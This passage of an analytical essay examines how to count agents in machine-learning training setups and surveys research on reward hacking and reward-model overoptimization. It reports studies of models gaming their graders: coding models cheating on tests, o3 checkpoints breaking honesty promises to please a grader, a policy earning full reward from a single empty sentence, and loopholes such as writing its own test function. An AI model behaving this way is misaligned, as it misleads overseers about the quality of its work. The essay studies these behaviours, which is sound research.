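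Ryan Carey, a researcher who works on the same kind of diagrams, made a related point in a comment on the Alignment Forum, where Kenton and colleagues had summarized their work. The test requires someone to first divide the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, and Carey doubted that there is always a correct division. It may be unclear, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Carey thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them in practice.

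Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, replied that repetition can supply the division. For example, a gambler's algorithm might repeatedly choose a slot machine and observe the payout. Its policy in the second round depends on the machine and the payout in the first. If the analyst removes the first round from the diagram, its influence remains as an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy, and the mechanisms are then whatever carries over from round to round. Everitt said that the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, which would have produced a different reflex in a different world. Not everyone will accept that answer, because it moves the agency from the reflex to the process that made it. Carey's objection is weaker against training setups than against animals, because engineers already distinguish the weights from their outputs.

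Each intervention on a mechanism also requires retraining whatever might respond, so a full set of experiments on a large language model would be infeasible. Kenton and colleagues allow thought experiments instead, and the counts for RLHF, GANs and self-play rely entirely on these. Everitt went further in the same discussion, saying that the work's main value was to clarify concepts and that it therefore hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

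In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize the dependence on variables. They say agency requires four properties: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs. They then argue that judging any of these requires a prior choice, which they call arbitrary. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues; Jonathan Richens co-authored both papers. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof to later work.

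Calling the choice of variables in a training setup "arbitrary" seems too strong. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that the analyst cares about and knows how to measure and change. For example, an analyst worried about reward tampering has good reason to include the reward, as does one worried about errors in the critic to include the critic's estimates. Once the variables are fixed, the rest of the procedure depends little on the analyst's preferences. Still, the group now states its claim more carefully. The 2022 abstract described an algorithm for discovering agents from data, and *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) adds that it works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

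Kenton's most important admission about counting, made in the same Alignment Forum discussion, was that merging variables could change the exact number of agents, as in the actor-critic system. Kenton had suggested merging them when asked about the resources the method requires, and expected that doing so would not change whether a system contains any agent at all.

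## The case for counting the whole as one agent, or the training process as the agent

Merging variables can turn the two agents of the actor-critic system into one. Jørgensen and colleagues consider such a merger legitimate, and count the group as one agent, if an observer can correctly predict what the group will do by treating its joint actions as the pursuit of a goal. Unlike many philosophers who write about group agency, they do not also require the members to share intentions or model one another's minds. The members may even want opposite things, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

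### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Suppose an analyst has a detailed causal model of a system and a simpler model with fewer variables. Comparing them takes two translations. One, written $\tau$, turns values in the detailed model into values in the simple one. The other, $\omega$, turns experiments on the detailed mechanisms into experiments on the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every experiment $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

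$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V);\, y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*;\, \omega(y)\big),$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. In other words, running the experiment on the detailed system and translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the experiment and running it on the simple system. The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to something an experimenter could do to the detailed system.

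The detailed model of one-step actor-critic contains the action, the state, the reward, the critic's estimates and the two utilities. The simple model keeps only the action, state and reward. Jørgensen and colleagues state in Proposition 17 that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that the simple model's single agent maximizes the true reward, although neither the actor nor the critic does.

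The proof works by substitution. For example, suppose the first action leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9, and the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. The expected reward is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.20$ for the first action and $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.55$ for the second. In the detailed model, the critic outputs these two numbers and the actor takes the action with the higher one. In the simple model, the agent compares the expected rewards directly. If an experimenter changes the chance of a reward to 0.7 in state 0 and 0.1 in state 1, the expected rewards become 0.58 and 0.16, and both models switch to the first action.

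This supplies the missing argument for the coarser diagram, and so for concluding that the system has an incentive to influence the state and the reward.

The simple model gets this result by leaving out the critic. It therefore cannot represent an experiment on the critic's estimates, such as one where someone reverses them by hand and the actor takes the worse action. The one-agent description holds for experiments that leave the critic free to learn.

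By the same reasoning, an ideal GAN would count as one agent, even though its two networks compete. Goodfellow and his co-authors showed in 2014 that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator minimizes twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated samples, minus $\log 4$. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. An observer could therefore leave out the discriminator and describe the GAN as one agent that tries to reproduce the data.

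A shared objective does not guarantee a single agent. In the small game with a common payoff, two separate players can settle on the worse pair of matching choices, which a single agent would never pick. The two-player and single-agent models therefore have different sets of outcomes, so the abstraction fails. Jørgensen and colleagues show that it succeeds if each player chooses as though moving first and correctly expects the other to play a best response. Ordinary gradient training does not meet this condition, because each network's update is computed with the other network held fixed.

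### Ruling out a collective agent

Any mechanism at all counts as an agent with a constant utility, since no choice could do better or worse. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its rule for choosing differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Their Proposition 16 says that a decision in a strong abstraction is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

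- Each detailed mechanism behind the decision stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The translation never turns two different inputs to the decision into the same input.

The first condition captures the main idea, that parts which do not adapt cannot add up to a whole that does. The second is needed because a simple model can make a fixed part seem to adapt. Suppose a fixed filter stops red parcels and lets orange ones through, and the simple model records both colours as "warm". If the share of red among the warm parcels rises from 20% to 80%, the filter will seem to have become four times as strict with warm parcels, although its rule has not changed.

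In a training setup, the proposition is useful mainly for collections of frozen networks. It gives no assurance about a decision that depends on a part that is still learning.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group behaves like one agent. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their country should pollute. A citizen's utility is $aq-bq^2-dQ^2$, where $q$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ vary from citizen to citizen. Pollution at home brings a benefit that levels off, and pollution anywhere does harm. They lowered the benefit for some citizens, as a tax might, and computed the new equilibrium among all the voters. They then trained a neural network to predict from these changes how the utilities of five imaginary agents, one per country, should change. They checked on 500 new cases whether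 the five agents polluted as much as the countries did.

The result depended on the voting rule. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random-dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The baseline in the table always predicts the equilibrium from before the change.

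| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Treating each country as an agent was bound to work well under VCG, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the one assumed for the country. Its success under median voting is more informative, since nothing in the set-up guaranteed it. With a random dictator, it predicts a country's behaviour worse than assuming that nothing changes. Part of this failure may be noise, as no model that outputs one number can predict the result of a lottery. Still, the simulation shows that the one-agent description can fail and can also hold to a degree.

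### When the critic is wrong

Proposition 17 assumes a critic that outputs the exact expected reward of every action, so it does not cover real critics, which make errors. Jørgensen and colleagues say their framework could accommodate parts that are only approximately rational. The rest of this subsection is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results.

Some errors in the critic don't change which action the actor takes. If the critic overrates both actions by 0.3, their order stays the same, and the actor still takes the better one.

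If the critic always overrates only the second action by 0.3, the whole is still one agent, but with a different goal. Suppose the true expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.4. The critic estimates them as 0.5 and 0.7, so the actor takes the second action, whereas an agent maximizing true reward would take the first. Whatever the payoffs, the actor takes the second action whenever its true expected reward plus 0.3 exceeds that of the first, just as an agent would if it were maximizing reward plus a bonus of 0.3 for choosing the second action. This goal and maximizing true reward lead to different choices only when the first action is better by less than 0.3, so an observer who tested only large differences in payoff would wrongly conclude that the system maximizes true reward.

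Errors that depend on the history of training are more damaging to the simple model. In the earlier example with payoffs of 4 and 1, the pair finds the better action from some starting estimates, but from others it stays with the worse one if it doesn't explore. The payoffs are the same in both runs, and the simple model has no variable that could explain the different outcomes. The analyst could add the critic's starting estimates, but that would bring the critic back into the model.

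Finally, on this definition, freezing the critic makes the pair at most a trivial agent, because the actor keeps taking the action with the higher estimate however the experimenter changes the states and rewards.

RLHF with a frozen reward model most resembles the case of the constant bonus. The policy and the reward model together behave like an agent that wants a high score, which is the annotators' approval plus an error that varies from answer to answer. We can accurately describe them as "one agent that wants to please the annotators" only as long as the error does not change which answers score highest.

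### The process that made the policy

Another proposal attributes agency to the training process rather than to the parts it shapes. Kenton and colleagues argue for it using the example of a thermostat. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room instead of heating it. The thermostat keeps working as before and makes a cold room colder, so by their causal test it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* adapts and is therefore an agent.

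Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would behave differently only if they were retrained in a different environment. They therefore count the training process as an agent and say that the frozen policy "in general" is not one. They regard this as a discovery about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This view explains why a frozen policy can look purposeful and still fail to react when its actions stop working. It is less helpful for counting agents, because a training process with two losses adapts towards two different scores and could still be one agent or two. Where the process ends is also unclear. Engineers adjust the reward when they dislike the results, and if their adjustments are part of the process, then the agent includes the company that employs them.

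The main objection is that some policies can learn while their weights are frozen. For example, a network might be trained over many episodes to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, with the levers swapping at unpredictable moments. Without memory, the network can do no better than settle on one lever. If it receives a record of its recent choices and rewards, training can teach it to change levers after a few failures. If the weights are then frozen and the levers swap again, the network with memory soon moves to the lever that gives the reward. Large language models have a similar ability, called in-context learning. A frozen model can read an error message, infer that a command does not work as expected, and try another.

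To pass the causal test, a system must notice when the effects of its actions change, and compensate. A frozen robot mouse that steers towards any cheese it sees would fail. It reacts to its surroundings, so it will follow the cheese to a new square, but if someone reverses its controls, it will steer away from the cheese indefinitely.

In-context learning is consistent with the causal test, but it weakens the claim about frozen policies. Across training runs, the weights carry over from round to round and so count as a mechanism. Within a single episode at the levers, the memory carries over and fills that role, and it adapts. The same frozen network is therefore an agent during an episode but not between episodes. The qualification "in general" allows for this exception, but it may be the usual case for language models.

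*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between learning which states to aim for and choosing actions that reach them. After training ends, only the choosing continues. In people, who never stop learning, both happen at once. The lever network shows that choosing well can itself involve a lot of learning.

### Optimizers that training produces

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose a system was trained for from any goal the system itself pursues. An image classifier, for example, has the purpose of low error but generally has no goal. They call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and a trained network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*. They warn that the base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer, whose objective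 could be different. They use the term *inner alignment* for the problem of making the two objectives agree.

Counting mesa-optimizers gives yet another number, which may be zero, one, or several if more than one network has learned to search. It need not match the count from the causal test, which includes even a critic that contains no search. A frozen planner with a fixed model of the world does contain a search, but it fails the causal test if it cannot detect that the world has changed.

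In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that a policy's goal may differ from its reward. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, and denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but the agent need not come to want it.

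For example, suppose a person trains an AI to put away rubbish, pressing a button after each success. Each press strengthens routines such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The AI later learns that the button drives its training. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since no earlier press strengthened thoughts about buttons. An AI that cared about tidying would also foresee that if it pressed the button itself, it would gradually come to care about something else.

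Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. Some algorithms provably converge on a reward-maximizing policy, but only under conditions that do not hold in the real world, where a system cannot try every action and survive.

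The argument has a limited scope and may not hold even within it. Turner added a note in 2023 that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. According to the thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The lever network makes this plausible, since PPO could train it, and once trained it tracks which lever gives reward and chooses that one.

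The other weak point is pretraining, whose effect the essay explicitly leaves unanalysed. The rubbish-collecting AI starts with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has read a great deal about reward and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner allows that if an agent already acts for the sake of reward, further rewards will strengthen that motive, and a language model may have thoughts of reward from the start.

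By 2025, coding models often cheated on their tests, and many readers took this as a refutation of Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner drafted a partial concession but withdrew it. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* explains that the original essay was never about *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended solution that scores well. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may be aiming to pass the tests rather than to get the reward that follows. The distinction is fair, but it makes the original claim harder to test, because both goals usually lead to the same program.

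### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate motives of this kind. They made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and the user prefers another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how an AI behaves, and this stage of training involves no reward. If both copies tend to write in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

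The two parties must want conflicting things. In preliminary experiments with one party at a time, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so a change in style might have been an attempt to please the user. OpenAI adds in a post on its alignment blog that the documents might simply remind the model of a style. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

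They then examined checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of training. The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as reinforcement learning went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The documents presented the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

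| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% comes close to meeting Turner's definition. In that condition, the late checkpoint usually gave up the task the leadership was said to want in order to do what it believed the grader would reward. Some of the drop may be due to the documents, which mention honesty so often that they pushed the early checkpoint towards it in both conditions. The difference between the conditions, which grew almost fivefold, is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

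This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves policies indifferent to reward as such. It does not show that o3 valued reward "intrinsically and primarily", which is what Turner denied. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to an end such as avoiding modification. They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Another of their results suggests that Turner's two behaviours, though different in principle, may develop together. After training to cheat on tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

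The experiment is also evidence against the view that all the agency lies in the training process. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour in response to a new belief about what its actions would earn, without any further reward. It was not strictly frozen, since training on the documents changed its weights. But reinforcement learning had evidently left something in the policy that connects beliefs about the grader to actions, and that view does not allow for this.

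### Disagreements about description and about behaviour

Abel and colleagues hold that agency exists only relative to a reference frame, so they would expect some of these disputes. One element of a frame is the boundary around the system. In their example of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, the boundary might enclose the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. The optimal policy can depend on that choice. In a training setup, the boundary could likewise enclose the policy, the policy and its critic, or the entire run.

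The analyst also chooses what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that maps each input to an action is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if it must respond differently to the same input after new experience. The argument over frozen policies is partly about this choice.

A frame must also specify which goals are meaningful. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° wants the room at 20°, and any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere. Requiring agents to be non-trivial excludes such cases, but this requirement is itself a choice of frame.

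Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains. This standard separates the disputes that concern only the level of description from those about how a system will behave:

| Dispute | Where both sides expect the same behaviour | Where they expect different behaviour |
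|---|---|---|
| Is an actor-critic system two agents or one that maximizes true reward? | The payoffs change and an accurate critic relearns them | The critic errs, or has stopped learning |
| Is a thermostat an agent, or only the thermostat with its designers? | Everywhere: the device stays as it is and a redesign would change it | Nowhere |
| Does a frozen policy contain a search or only fixed responses? | Situations like those in training | New situations, where a search could find actions that training never rewarded |
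| Does a policy seek reward or the intended result? | The grader rewards what the developers intend | The policy believes that the grader rewards something else |

The thermostat dispute is only about words, and an analyst can settle it by saying which system they mean. The same is true of the actor-critic dispute only while the critic is accurate. In RLHF, the policy usually trains against a reward model that is imperfect and no longer learning, so treating the two as one agent with the annotators' goals can lead to wrong predictions.

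## Exploitation when the other part is frozen

Researchers describe the failures of reward models as contests, saying that a policy "games" or "attacks" its reward model, even when the reward model is frozen. Exploitation still happens when one part is frozen, so it doesn't require two parts adapting to each other, and the simplest case involves no learning.

### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

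Suppose ten options are each worth exactly 0, and a scorer rates each one with a random error from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so someone who picks the top-scoring option expects to gain about 1.54 and gains nothing. Choosing the highest score causes the overestimate because it favors options with large positive errors. With $n$ options, the average highest score approaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$ as $n$ grows, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

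Real options differ in value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of the true value $X$ and an independent error $Z$. If both are normal with mean zero, an option with score $s$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] \;=\; s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true values and the errors have equal variance, half of the winning score is true value on average. The chooser gets less than the score indicated but still gains by searching further, because the expected true value rises with the score. Errors of this kind therefore cannot explain a training run in which the score goes up while quality goes down.

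Quality falls only if the errors are worst among the highest scores. Suppose the values of ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution, and a scorer rates these answers with perfect accuracy. But each answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being nonsense worth −3, which the scorer rates 5. A set of ten answers seldom includes nonsense, but a set of a thousand does 63% of the time, and the nonsense then almost always gets the highest score.

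| Options | All worth 0: winning score | Value and error vary equally: winning score | True value of that winner | Rare nonsense: true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.71 |

The values in the last column rise and then collapse, although the scorer stays the same and the only change is that the chooser selects from more answers.

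### Hackable rewards and exploitable world models

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect score is immune to such reversals. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of a proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ with

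$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. This definition fixes both reward functions and does not include an opponent.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, even though cleaning two rooms is worth twice as much. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot makes a definite choice for each room. If the robot can choose at random, a reversal is possible. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6, while one that cleans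 the attic half the time and the kitchen every time has a proxy score of only 0.5 but a true value of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, roughly a policy and every sufficiently small change to it. Then any two reward functions are hackable on the full set unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, since these sets contain open sets too. But for a finite set of policies, there is usually an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

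The theorem is a weaker warning about actual training than it sounds. It covers every reversal, including those involving behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Read strictly, the theorem may not even apply to language models. Possible prompts and partial answers vastly outnumber a model's weights, so adjusting the weights cannot make every small change to the policy separately.

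Some agents also plan inside a learned *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and a plan can look good only because the predictions are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure by keeping the reward function and replacing the world. The real transition probabilities $\mathcal T$ and the learned ones $\mathcal T'$ are *exploitable* if some pair of policies satisfies

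$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

The earlier proof does not apply here because expected reward is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses the gradients of the real and predicted reward. If these point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one reward and lower the other. If they point in the same direction throughout an open set, the two models rank all policies identically. An imperfect world model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, with the same two exceptions as before. The theorem on reward functions is a special case of this result. Both results assume finitely many states and actions.

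Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less here. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable world model. It also corrects the older theorem on finite lists, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

Any exploitable pair of world models can be turned into a hackable pair of reward functions, but some hackable pairs of reward functions can't be turned into exploitable pairs of world models. If one reward function gives reward for pressing a left button and another for pressing a right button, they conflict however the world responds, so no error about the world could produce the conflict. The conversion builds its second reward function to fit the two policies in question, so I think it is stronger evidence that model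 exploitation and reward hacking have the same form than that they have the same cause.

A more practical result concerns the size of reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event. No pair of policies can then be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both worlds as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, is at most

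$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 11 steps. Cutting the error $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the limit to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate supports planning only about nine times as far.

### Gold and proxy reward models

In 2022, testing whether reward models mislead a policy in practice was expensive because researchers needed fresh human judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine-tenths of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then froze each proxy and optimized against it, using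 either PPO or *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

They measured optimization by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

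$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In each curve, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, so the gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. This makes the curve more credible, even though they found the formulas by trial and error.

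Best-of-n is the most telling case for how many adaptive parts are required, because overoptimization happens even though the weights of both the policy and the reward model stay fixed.

How much of the fall counts as "reward hacking" depends partly on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only for a policy that was optimized for a proxy correlated with the true reward and ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. On the RL curve, it returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. A policy could therefore lose much of its gain long before it meets this definition.

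Larger reward models did better. $\beta$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and for RL a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size. Proxies of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

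The size of the policy mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If exploiting a reward model were a skill, one would expect the more capable policy to be better at it, but two policy sizes are too few to settle whether it is.

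Gao and colleagues left the effect of the number of comparisons without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model much like the ten options. Answers have independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $M$ comparisons give information about which are better. A policy with a divergence of at most $K$ cannot gain more than

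$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further optimization cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons carry too little information about which answers are best.

In tests of the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the highest gold score that each proxy made possible grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The score therefore grows slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

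The theory explains why the true reward has a limit better than it explains why the true reward falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives each answer its expected value given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward, so optimizing harder never lowers the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that score some answers higher than the comparisons justify. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

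### The same curve with no reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found a similar rise and fall. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They used seven settings of the penalty $\beta$ to vary how far the models moved from the reference model, and measured how often GPT-4 judged the models' summaries better than the human-written ones.

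Win rates rose at first and then fell as divergence increased. Models with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse on the rest. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues, with win rates in place of gold scores, fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well as the RL formula, so the shared formula is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

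Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a loss that very different models can minimize. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference model considers equally likely. Annotators compare only the first two, and prefer each once. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities the trained model gives those two answers, and is lowest when they are equal. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, although nobody has judged the third answer. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

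Calling this exploitation is a stretch. DPO never samples new answers from the policy and scores them, as PPO does, although one can say that the policy exploits the reward model implicit in its own probabilities. A hump-shaped curve can also come from poor extrapolation from too few comparisons, so it doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting weaknesses in a scorer.

### A policy that scores full marks and solves nothing

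Mathematics gives a clearer test, because anyone can check the final answer. Some developers train policies on maths problems with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The only reward was the score from a frozen process reward model.

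With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model scores each step for errors, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step, so a sentence with no mathematics to get wrong received the maximum reward.

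To see what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 competition, then reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. Rewording lowered the average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so by this measure 43% of the gain from training came from style. The rest did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since other features, such as more elaborate working, could also survive rewording and raise the reward.

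The experiment shows that reward can rise without accuracy rising. But the policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so the experiment is poor evidence of how much accuracy a stronger policy would lose.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models. They took eight flawed solutions and used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the score when added.

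| Reward model | Flawed solutions, unaltered | With the 100 added tokens | Reward reached by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | Over 0.8 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.29 | 0.35 | Not tried |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

The Qwen model withstood the deliberate attack but failed completely under ordinary training. This is probably because the attack had to keep the flawed steps, and a single bad step kept the score down, while the policy could leave out the solution altogether. A reward model's resistance to an adversary with one set of moves is therefore weak evidence that it is safe under a search with other moves.

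### What determines when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) reports that when the scorer is fixed, occasional cheating by the starting policy does not reliably predict that exploitation will take over sooner. The study covers 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes, in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one environment, the policy could write its own test function, which the checker would run. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the real tests or exploiting the loophole.

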